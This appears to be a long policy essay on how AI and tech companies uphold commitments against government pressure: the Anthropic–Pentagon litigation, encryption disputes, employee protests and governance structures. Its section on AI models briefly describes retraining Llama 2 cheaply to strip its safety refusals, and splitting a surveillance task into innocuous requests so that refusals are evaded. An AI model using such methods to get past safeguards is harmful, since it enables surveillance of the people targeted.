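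In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority argument, by Katsas and Rao, depends on the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. The majority treated this training as manipulating a product to deny its user a function. It also thought the Pentagon had reason to doubt whether Claude would work when needed, because a dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation.

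Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's lack of a remote "kill switch" did not reassure him, because the military would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would train each of them.

Both of the incidents behind the ruling look less serious in Lin's account. Government lawyers had told her about refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in an overseas operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.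 The company took no action to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection. Still, a commander could reasonably find the executive's question unsettling.

The larger problem with the majority's reading is its breadth. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, a defence secretary could exclude any of these developers. The main limit is that no less intrusive measure can be reasonably available, and the majority did not apply it very strictly. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

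Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

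The different definitions explain why the courts disagreed about the statutes. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts did conflict over the Constitution. The majority found no violation of due process, because the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March and considered the company's response before denying reconsideration in June. It rejected the free speech claim because Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin had focused instead on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the dispute.

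The evidence on motive supports parts of both rulings. Hegseth issued his ultimatum over the contract term two days before Amodei's public refusal. Michael's memo lists the restrictive terms as the first thing that increased the risk, before the press coverage. But a disagreement over military terms can't explain why the government tried to remove Claude from agencies with no military role, or to cut off Anthropic's private customers. The D.C. Circuit did not have to explain those measures because it reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law.

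### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

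The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, though a dissent and a conflicting ruling in California improve Anthropic's chances.

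In the meantime, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. Anthropic cannot supply the Pentagon directly or through contractors working on Pentagon projects, but civilian agencies may use Claude.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's direct loss was small, because the Pentagon agreement was worth about 1% of its annual revenue. The Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, but government lawyers argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

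The wider ban could have cost far more. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100% and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had a reason to overstate the harm, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

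Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's post. In the rule for when a commitment holds, G is the loss that Anthropic could avoid by giving in. Hegseth's ban on business with contractors had greatly increased G, and the injunction reduced it again. Government lawyers later cited Anthropic's growth in the spring as evidence that the designation had done no harm. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked most of the measures. Anthropic's continued growth and its stock market listing in November therefore show that it could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, but not that it could have comfortably survived the full ban.

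A smaller company might not have lasted until the injunction. If a start-up earned 80% of its revenue from defence contractors and lost the same share of that revenue that Anthropic feared losing, its total revenue would fall by 40 to 80%. It would also have to pay for two lawsuits.

Because of the remaining exclusion, Anthropic may still lose customers who have no legal duty to leave. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude only for commercial work could probably keep it, but dropping Claude everywhere may be cheaper than proving to the Pentagon that its commercial and defense work are separate.

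### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The government's case still lets companies refuse to sell to the military. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objected to a supplier selling a system the military depends on and then reserving control over lawful uses of it. Commanders have to know before an operation starts whether their tools will work. Unlike Amodei, who answers to Anthropic's board, they also answer to an elected government.

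Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. That would be dangerous if drones attacked a ship at night and only an autonomous system could respond fast enough, because the captain couldn't wait for the company to answer the phone. Anthropic may have meant the offer as flexibility, but Michael took it as a demand for "an approval role" in operations.

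However, Anthropic's usage policy could not have stopped the captain, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The captain could have acted and left any legal dispute for later. The government's concern applies more strongly to refusals trained into the model, because those could make the system fail during the attack.

The argument for Anthropic starts from a company's ordinary freedom not to sell. An engineering firm may decline to certify a bridge for loads it thinks unsafe, even if the law would allow them, and the customer may hire another firm. Anthropic told the Pentagon about its limits in advance and offered to help it switch suppliers. A refusal is not much of a veto when the customer has alternatives, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors.

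This defence becomes weaker as more suppliers adopt the same limit. If every company able to build such a system refused, unelected executives would in effect be deciding national defence policy. Congress could resolve that by passing a law on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, which would bind both the Pentagon and its suppliers. But in February 2026 only one supplier was refusing, and the Pentagon could have solved its problem by ending the contract.

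## Technical limits under legal orders

Anthropic's contract banned two uses of Claude, but the company had no technical way to stop the Pentagon from breaking the ban. Some companies that handle private data use a stronger method. They design their products so that the company itself can't do what a government might order. This design raises C, the cost of undoing the promise, in the rule for when a commitment holds, because a company may need months of engineering before it can read data it has no key to.

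The usual tool is end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company carrying the message never has the key, so it can't read the message even if a court orders it to.

### Four tests

Lavabit, a small American email service, promised to release private information only if the courts compelled it, according to EFF, a digital rights group. It encrypted paying customers' stored mail so that, in theory, only the customer could read it. But Judge Agee explained in *In Re* (2014) that Lavabit itself held the keys to a second layer of encryption, which protected mail and passwords travelling to and from its servers. It used only five pairs of keys for more than 400,000 customers. Anyone with those keys could intercept a customer's password and use it to open the stored mail.

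In June 2013 a court ordered the email provider Lavabit to help the FBI collect one customer's metadata, such as the times and addresses of emails. The customer was widely reported to be the intelligence leaker Edward Snowden. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, refused, then offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days or when his schedule allowed. The government wanted the data in real time and had no way to check what he supplied, so it obtained a warrant for Lavabit's encryption keys. Levison gave the FBI an 11-page printout of the keys in tiny, largely illegible type. A judge then fined him and Lavabit $5,000 a day, and within two days he handed over usable keys and closed the service.

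The FBI had lost six weeks of data, and some customers lost email they had stored nowhere else. An appeals court upheld the fines in 2014 without deciding whether the law on collecting metadata can force a company to give up its keys. Lavabit had failed to raise that issue properly in the lower court, according to the legal website Just Security. Levison relaunched Lavabit in 2017 with end-to-end encryption.

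Apple had more control over its situation in 2016. The FBI had a locked iPhone belonging to one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone forced a delay between passcode guesses and could erase its data after ten wrong ones. On 16 February a court ordered Apple to help. In Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), chief executive Tim Cook wrote that the FBI wanted a new version of the operating system that would remove these protections and let a computer enter the guesses. At 12 guesses a second, a computer would try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 14 minutes.

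Cook wrote that the software the FBI wanted did not exist and was "too dangerous to create". Apple told the court that building it would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks. This was a trivial amount of work for a company of Apple's size, but Apple refused because it thought the software would endanger its other customers and set a precedent.

No higher court settled whether the government could force Apple to write the software. On 28 March prosecutors reported that the FBI had got into the phone with an outside vendor's help. Apple had kept its promise, but its technical limit lasted only until somebody found a flaw. According to the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), one FBI unit chief knew that a vendor was almost 90% of the way to a solution, but he had only just begun asking vendors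 for help when the government went to court. The phone held nothing about the plot. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018) reported that a senior official said the bureau had seen the phone as "the poster child case" for its wider campaign for access to encrypted devices. So the FBI probably wanted the precedent as well as the data.

Signal, a messaging app run by a nonprofit, keeps almost no records about its users. In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded information on two phone numbers, one of which had no Signal account. For the other, Signal's developer could supply only the dates the user had joined and the account had last connected to the service. A subpoena from California in 2021 produced the same two kinds of information. Signal avoided Lavabit's problem because it had no list of contacts to hand over and no key that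 would open everyone's messages. The legal demands on Signal were also easier to meet, since a subpoena covers existing records and doesn't order a company to start keeping new ones.

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to develop and maintain the ability to help with warrants. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, explain that this can include the ability to remove encryption the company has applied. The company needs permission to reveal the notice, so its customers may never learn why a product has changed.

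In February 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received a notice covering iCloud users worldwide. The target was Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional setting that keeps the keys to most iCloud data on the user's devices. Later that month Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in Britain. Ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes, are now end-to-end encrypted in Britain only for people who had already turned ADP on. For everyone else there, Apple holds the keys and can unlock the data in response to a warrant. iMessage is still end-to-end encrypted, but an ordinary iCloud backup can contain a key to the user's messages.

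Apple maintains that it has "never built a backdoor or master key" and never will. Withdrawing Advanced Data Protection (ADP) from the UK is consistent with that statement, but British customers still lost the protection. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thought that Apple had in effect complied by withdrawing ADP. But if the first notice covered users worldwide, withdrawing it in one country would not have been enough to comply.

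American pressure may have done more than Apple's design to protect users outside Britain. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. By October Britain had reportedly replaced the first notice with one aimed at British users, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. Apple's first legal challenge ended because of a "change of circumstances", and the company brought a second in July 2026, according to the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026).

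On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed, against the government's wishes, that Apple had received a notice. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and a full hearing is likely in the first half of 2027. New users in Britain still can't turn on Advanced Data Protection. Existing users have it, but will eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts. Apple can't turn it off for them, and had set no deadline by 19 November, according to a MacRumors report cited in *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

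The British government argues that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home and that "the online world is no different". It also objects to public safety decisions being made in "the boardrooms of technology companies", much as the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's restrictions. The comparison with a home is incomplete, because a search warrant doesn't require builders to keep a spare key to every house. But police can break down a locked door, and they often can't force their way into well-encrypted data.

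| Case | What the state demanded | What the company could do | What users ended up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavabit, 2013 | Metadata on one customer, then the keys | Hand over keys that protected everyone's traffic | No service until 2017 |
| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | New software to help unlock one phone | Write the software | The same protection, except on phones the vendor's method could open |
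| Signal, 2016 and 2021 | Existing account records | Supply two dates for an account | The same protection |
| Apple's ADP in Britain, since 2025 | The ability to access iCloud data | Redesign ADP or withdraw it | No ADP for new users; existing users keep it for now |

### Leaving the market

A company that can't comply with an order and won't redesign its product may have to leave the country. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, threatened in 2023 to withdraw from Britain if a new online safety law forced the app to weaken its encryption. The threat was fairly credible because a nonprofit has little revenue to lose. Withdrawing would have kept Signal's commitment to strong encryption, but its British users would have lost the app that protected them.

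Google left a much larger market, China, although it was technically able to comply with the government's demands. It had opened a censored search engine there in 2006. In January 2010 it announced that hackers in China had targeted the Gmail accounts of human rights activists, and that it was no longer willing to censor results. That March it began redirecting mainland users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. China's filters still blocked sensitive results, and the authorities later blocked Google's search altogether, so most people there were left with censored Chinese search engines.

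In August 2018, The Intercept revealed that Google had been working since 2017 on Dragonfly, a censored search app for China. The number of internet users in China had roughly doubled since 2010, to about 800 million. In October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company could answer well over 99% of queries there and suggested that people looking up cancer treatments would get better information. He had a point, but Google could have made the same argument in 2010, when it decided to stop censoring its search results in China.

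After protests from staff and politicians, a Google executive told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had terminated Dragonfly, its project to build a censored search engine for China. Google had already absorbed the losses from leaving China, but the potential gain from returning grew with the Chinese market. Google faced no technical barrier to returning, since filtering search results is ordinary engineering.

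### What carries over to AI models

A messaging company can deliver a message without reading it, but an AI model normally has to process a request in readable form to answer it. Signal keeps its promise not to read messages by giving up the ability to read them. An AI company that promises to prevent mass surveillance has to control what its customers do, which usually means seeing their requests. It could run its models on servers that hide requests from its own staff, as Apple does for some of its AI features, but it would then lose much of its ability to notice misuse.

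How much control an AI company keeps depends largely on where the model runs:

| Where the model runs | What the company can see | What it can stop | How a government can get around the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's cloud | Requests and answers, unless it has given up access | Individual requests or the whole service | Press or order the company to change its filters |
| A copy the customer holds | Usually only what the customer shares | Little, apart from supplying new versions | Ignore the contract, or alter the copy if it has the access and skill |
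| Open weights that anyone can download | Nothing | Nothing, once people have copies | Download the model and retrain it |

A company can best enforce a limit in its own cloud, which is why OpenAI cites its cloud-only terms as a safeguard. But if a government orders the company to remove the limit, it already has the means to comply on its servers, as Lavabit did.

For the copies of Claude on military networks, Anthropic held no requests that a legal order could make it hand over, and it had no block that an order could make it lift. But it also had no way to enforce its limits on how those copies were used.

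Releasing a model's weights gives up even more control, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies, as Meta found with Llama. A government with a good enough open model doesn't need any company's permission, which also weakens the limits other developers set. Those limits then matter mainly when the restricted model is better than the open ones or the government already depends on it.

Refusals trained into a model can work even on a network that the developer can't reach. But if someone can retrain the model, refusals are much easier to remove than encryption. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues spent less than $200 retraining versions of Llama 2 to undo their safety training. Afterwards the largest version refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests. Retraining one of today's largest models costs more, but far less than building it.

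A customer can also get around a refusal without modifying the model, by splitting the task into separate requests. If a model refused to profile two million people from their phones' location records, an agency could ask it to find where each phone is overnight, then ask separately which phones are regularly at a certain address. A delivery company might ask the same questions, and a model that processes one request at a time has no information about who is asking or why.

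A trained refusal resembles the iPhone's passcode protections in that a developer that still has the weights can make a version of the model without it, even if no such version exists yet. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and the FBI's order to Apple raised much the same question of whether a government can force a company to build a less restricted product. Neither dispute produced a ruling on that question.

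A company comes closest to being truly unable to comply with an order when its model never learned the dangerous skill. Moonshot tried this by removing cyberattack material from Kimi's training data, but the model kept most of its hacking ability. Leaving out data may work better for narrow subjects, such as how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous. It would do little to prevent surveillance, because summarising a dissident's file takes the same skill as summarising a customer's.

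### Control gives governments a reason for distrust

Governments worry about a supplier that keeps control of its product, even if it uses that control only to enforce limits it has disclosed. The FBI rejected Levison's offer to collect the data himself partly because it couldn't verify the data he handed over. The D.C. Circuit counted Anthropic's control over how it trains Claude against the company. A provider that can block one request in its cloud could also block a request that a commander urgently needs, or shut off the whole service.

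An AI company that gives up technical control has to trust the customer to obey the contract. If it keeps control, the customer has to trust the company to use that control only to enforce the contract, and a government that doesn't may look for another supplier or try to punish the company.

The two sides could reduce the problem by agreeing on a fixed version of the model, letting the government test it, and requiring both to approve any change to its filters. This would prevent the company from adding a restriction during an operation and the government from quietly removing one. But they would have to renegotiate for each new model, and developers now release new models every few months. The arrangement would also fail if the government could legally order the company to approve a change.

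## Employees, customers and public exposure

A company can rewrite its policy without asking its staff or customers, but they can leave in response. In the rule for when a commitment holds, staff and customers mostly raise S, the penalty for dropping the commitment, by resigning, refusing work or cancelling subscriptions. Leaks and press reports raise p, the chance that anybody notices it was dropped.

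A company might ignore a long petition but worry about a single resignation, because scarce skills give employees more leverage than numbers do. As an invented example, suppose 600 employees sign a letter, managers expect 5% of them to leave, and replacing each one costs $1 million. The expected cost is $30 million. Now suppose one leading researcher's departure could delay by a month a product that earns $500 million a month. Even a 10% chance of that departure has an expected cost of $50 million.

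### Project Maven and the letter of 2026

Google employees who opposed the company's work on Project Maven won in 2018. By mid-May nearly 4,000 had signed a petition against it and about a dozen had resigned, Gizmodo reported. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired, and days later it published its AI principles. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, citing the principles and its lack of some government certifications.

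Google employees objected again on 27 April 2026, while the company was negotiating to put its Gemini models on classified networks. More than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The organisers said Google had proposed contract language on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but they thought nobody could enforce it on a classified network. Within about a day, news broke that Google had signed the contract.

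| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified work, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Nearly 4,000 | Over 600 at first, later about 1,000 by one researcher's estimate |
| Resignations | About a dozen by May | At least four by late October |
| Labour market | Technology companies competed hard for engineers | Layoffs and automation, though leading AI researchers were still scarce |
| Internal channels | Busy mailing lists and an internal social network | Google had shut down many of the lists and the network |
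| Rivals' conduct | Others were willing to do the work, and the Pentagon did not punish Google for leaving | OpenAI and xAI had signed, and the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing |
| Outcome | Google let the contract expire | Google signed, and told staff it "proudly" works with the military |

The share of employees who signed fell even more sharply than the number, because Google's parent company had roughly twice as many employees by 2026. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports interviews with current and former staff who thought their leverage had weakened. One of them, Laura Nolan (who resigned from Google over Maven and is not the reporter), blamed layoffs and the closure of the internal channels. A Google DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them.

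The labour market can't be the whole explanation. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reported that Google workers delivered the petition in July 2026. They could still organise on a large scale, at least over their own jobs, which is probably a safer cause.

Companies also had more to lose by refusing. Google executives reportedly told staff in 2018 that Maven was worth only about $9 million. By 2026, a refusal meant giving up a growing market and perhaps being treated as Anthropic was. The two episodes differed in too many ways to say which difference decided the outcome, but I would give more weight to the government's threat than to the number of signatures.

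The Maven protest had one late effect. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had backed out of Maven in 2018. At most, this slowed the negotiations, and it may have given Google's managers a reason to prove they wouldn't back out again.

### Turner's attempt to change the contract

While working at Google DeepMind, Alex Turner spent about two months trying to stop the deal or improve it. The account below is his own, and he accepts that readers can't check his descriptions of private conversations.

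Turner reasoned that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit. He also distrusted coalitions, because managers could offer a few members large bonuses to stay, leaving the rest unsure who was still committed. He therefore focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose any deal without limits. In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, although Google had stayed publicly silent.

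Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal that included two limits on Google's AI. It would not select and engage targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, and it would not turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the legal memoranda behind the intended uses and decline any uses that failed its standards. A seven-person body of senior staff would advise on contracts. Managers could overrule its advice, but a yearly report to AI employees would disclose when they had done so.

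He sent this to Demis Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, whose team told him a response would take months. Google signed that month, and Turner left. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported his reasons in July.

Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to resign. Turner may be right, but Dean may also have pressed hard and lost, or decided that he could do more by staying. The letter's organisers said Google had itself proposed limits to the Pentagon, so somebody in the company was apparently arguing for them. Turner's experience is better evidence about timing, since a review that takes months is too slow to affect a contract agreed in weeks.

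Google told the BBC that it follows "a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts", including compliance with its usage policies and AI principles (BBC report quoted in Slashdot, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026). It also said that employees have safe channels for raising concerns and that it forbids retaliation. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned in October, objected that Google seemed to have no veto over the Pentagon's use of its AI and little visibility into it. A review before signing doesn't answer that objection, because the reviewers can't know what the customer will later do.

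### The cost of speaking out

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who worked on electricity grids at Google DeepMind, resigned the same month over the company's American and Israeli military contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal. Before that, she had tried to persuade colleagues. She said managers refused to let her raise Project Nimbus at a team meeting, and that the company deleted links she posted if they contained the word "genocide".

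Her contract also barred her from disparaging Google for life. Such a clause lowers p, since the people who know most about a broken promise risk a lawsuit if they talk. British law voids agreements that stop workers from reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, but it may not cover a former employee who objects to a lawful contract only on moral grounds.

Liguori spoke to the press anyway and published the terms. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that Google first said it would ease them for new employees. In early November, an executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving, according to Breese's *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026). OpenAI had retreated in a similar way in 2024, after Vox reported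 that departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a gag clause. Both companies gave way quickly, probably because such clauses are embarrassing to defend and they lost little by dropping them, but Google has kept the military contracts.

Resignations also weaken the cause, because each departing objector leaves behind a staff that is, on average, more comfortable with the work. One current DeepMind employee told the BBC that a pipeline of people early in their careers could fill the empty posts, and called this a possible "changing of the guard".

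### The union at Google DeepMind

A union could give objectors a way to bargain without leaving. In May 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind's London office voted by 98% to seek recognition, jointly with another union, Unite. The figure says little about the office as a whole, because other employees had no vote, as Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, noted. They asked for three things:

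- the return of Google's deleted exclusions on weapons and surveillance
- an independent ethics body
- a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters reported that the two sides then had 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend, and that the unions could apply for compulsory recognition if the talks failed.

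*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the union, reported that by 1 December the staff were preparing for a ballot covering about 1,200 people. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google has let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices under a new law on workplace access. Prospect's recruiting may bring in more members or divide them.

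Winning the ballot would not settle the argument about weapons. In a statement quoted in AFP's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, Google described the request it rejected as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". Management now argues that staff can't negotiate over which contracts the company takes. Its legal case is fairly strong because compulsory recognition in Britain normally covers only pay, hours and holiday unless the employer agrees to more. The right to refuse a project is the most promising of the demands because it looks like a term of employment, whereas restoring the old principles would mean telling Google whom it can sell to.

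The union's power would come mainly from the threat of a strike. Steinhorn's interviewees stressed that the researchers are hard to replace and that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been very direct and had always worked by making controversial projects too burdensome to continue. But Google also has Gemini developers in California, outside the proposed bargaining unit, and could move some of the work there.

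### The backlash against OpenAI

OpenAI had to answer to both staff and customers when it announced its Pentagon agreement on 27 February 2026. Nearly 900 OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to refuse the same uses Anthropic had refused. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, wrote that OpenAI employees should assume by default that the company had "caved and framed it as not caving".

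A campaign to delete ChatGPT spread over the weekend. City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash* reported that uninstalls of the app rose almost 300% from Friday to Saturday, compared with a typical daily change of 9%. Claude overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's free app chart in the United States, and Anthropic announced record sign-ups every day that week.

These figures measure the speed of the reaction much better than its size. City AM named no source for the uninstall figure and gave no starting number. If 100,000 people had deleted the app on Friday, about 400,000 would have done so on Saturday, still a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Many of those deleting it would have been free users, and deleting the app doesn't cancel a paid subscription.

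On Monday evening Sam Altman announced the additional language on domestic surveillance. He admitted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". At least one senior employee still resigned. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the robotics team, announced her departure on 7 March.

Altman's apology is good evidence that the reaction influenced the amendment, but staff, customers and lawyers all complained over the same three days, so the timing can't show whose complaints mattered. Kalinowski's resignation came too late to have caused the change, though managers may have feared departures like hers, especially after OpenAI's staff had forced out most of a board in 2023. The Pentagon also had to agree to the amendment, and it had good reason to keep a replacement happy because it had just lost Anthropic. The new language dealt with surveillance, the focus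 of public alarm, and left the weapons terms alone. This is what one would expect if OpenAI was answering its critics, but also if surveillance was the easier concession for the Pentagon.

Google's deal two months later is a rough comparison. It attracted much less attention, and no amendment followed, although Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI at Cambridge, told Nolan that its terms looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. One Google researcher suspected the company was hoping people had moved on. But Google depends far less on one consumer app than OpenAI does, so even a large boycott of Gemini might not have changed its position.

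### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft's case differs because its standard terms already prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so nobody had to persuade the company to adopt a new limit. Employees had protested for more than a year against its work for the Israeli military, and in May 2025 the company said reviews had found no evidence that its products had been used to harm people in Gaza.

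On 6 August The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The reporters relied on leaked company documents and interviews. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. That month it also fired several employees over protests that included a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith.

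On 25 September Smith told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the company had looked only at its own business records, not at the customer's content, and he thanked The Guardian for information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself.

The protests kept attention on the issue, but the leak probably mattered most, because it provided the evidence that was new by September. The terms and the protesters had both been there in May, when Microsoft found no evidence of a breach. It also helped that Microsoft gave up little business by enforcing the terms, since it cut off only some services to one unit and kept its other work with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its recordings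 out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August article, several weeks before the company acted.

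## Company charters, trusts and foundation ownership

Staff and customers can usually punish a company for dropping a promise only after its leaders have decided to drop it. Charters, trusts and foundations affect the decision itself by changing who the directors are, what they must consider and who can replace them. These structures generally protect a broad purpose and let the company's leaders decide on particular limits, such as a ban on weapons work.

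| Structure | Who appoints directors | Who can amend the rule | Who can sue over the mission | Who controls a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | Directors and a majority of the shareholders' votes | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Directors, then shareholders |
| Anthropic since its public offering | A trust for four of seven seats, the founders for the other three | Several groups together | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Directors, then the founders |
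| Danish industrial foundation | Mostly the foundation, through its votes | The foundation's board, with official permission | A state regulator can act against the foundation's board | The foundation |
| Founder voting control | The founders | Directors and the founders | Usually nobody | Directors and the founders |
| Veto share | The other shareholders | The other shareholders, if the veto holder agrees | The veto holder, if its terms allow | The veto holder can block a sale but not force one |

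### Public benefit corporations

An ordinary company's directors have limited freedom to put a mission ahead of shareholders. The two men who controlled Craigslist, a classified advertising site, set up a takeover defence to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against them, holding that the directors of a for-profit company could not use such a defence for a goal unconnected to shareholder value.

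Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the people affected by the company's conduct and the stated public benefit, but the law doesn't rank these interests. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that carefully discussed a weapons contract would almost certainly pass this test whether it approved or refused the contract.

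Members of the public can't sue over a failure to balance these interests, even if the charter is supposed to benefit them. Shareholders can sue if together they own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic, 2% was worth $35 billion on the first day of trading, but about 24,000 shares at the offer price would have met the $2 million threshold. A university endowment or a group of activists could afford that many. Shareholders who sued would still have to convince a judge that no sensible director could have made the decision.

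A company can also give up public benefit corporation status fairly easily. In 2020 Delaware lowered the threshold for doing so from two-thirds of the shares to the ordinary majority needed to amend a charter, once the directors have proposed the change. This made the status less daunting to adopt, as Veeva did the next year, but also easier to abandon. Where one person controls the votes, that person can supply the majority alone, and xAI dropped its status in Nevada without telling the public.

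### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The benefit-corporation form sets out what directors should consider, but shareholders still choose the directors. Anthropic therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the company's only share of Class T stock. The share has no economic rights and no expiration date, and the trustees use it to elect a majority of the board (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

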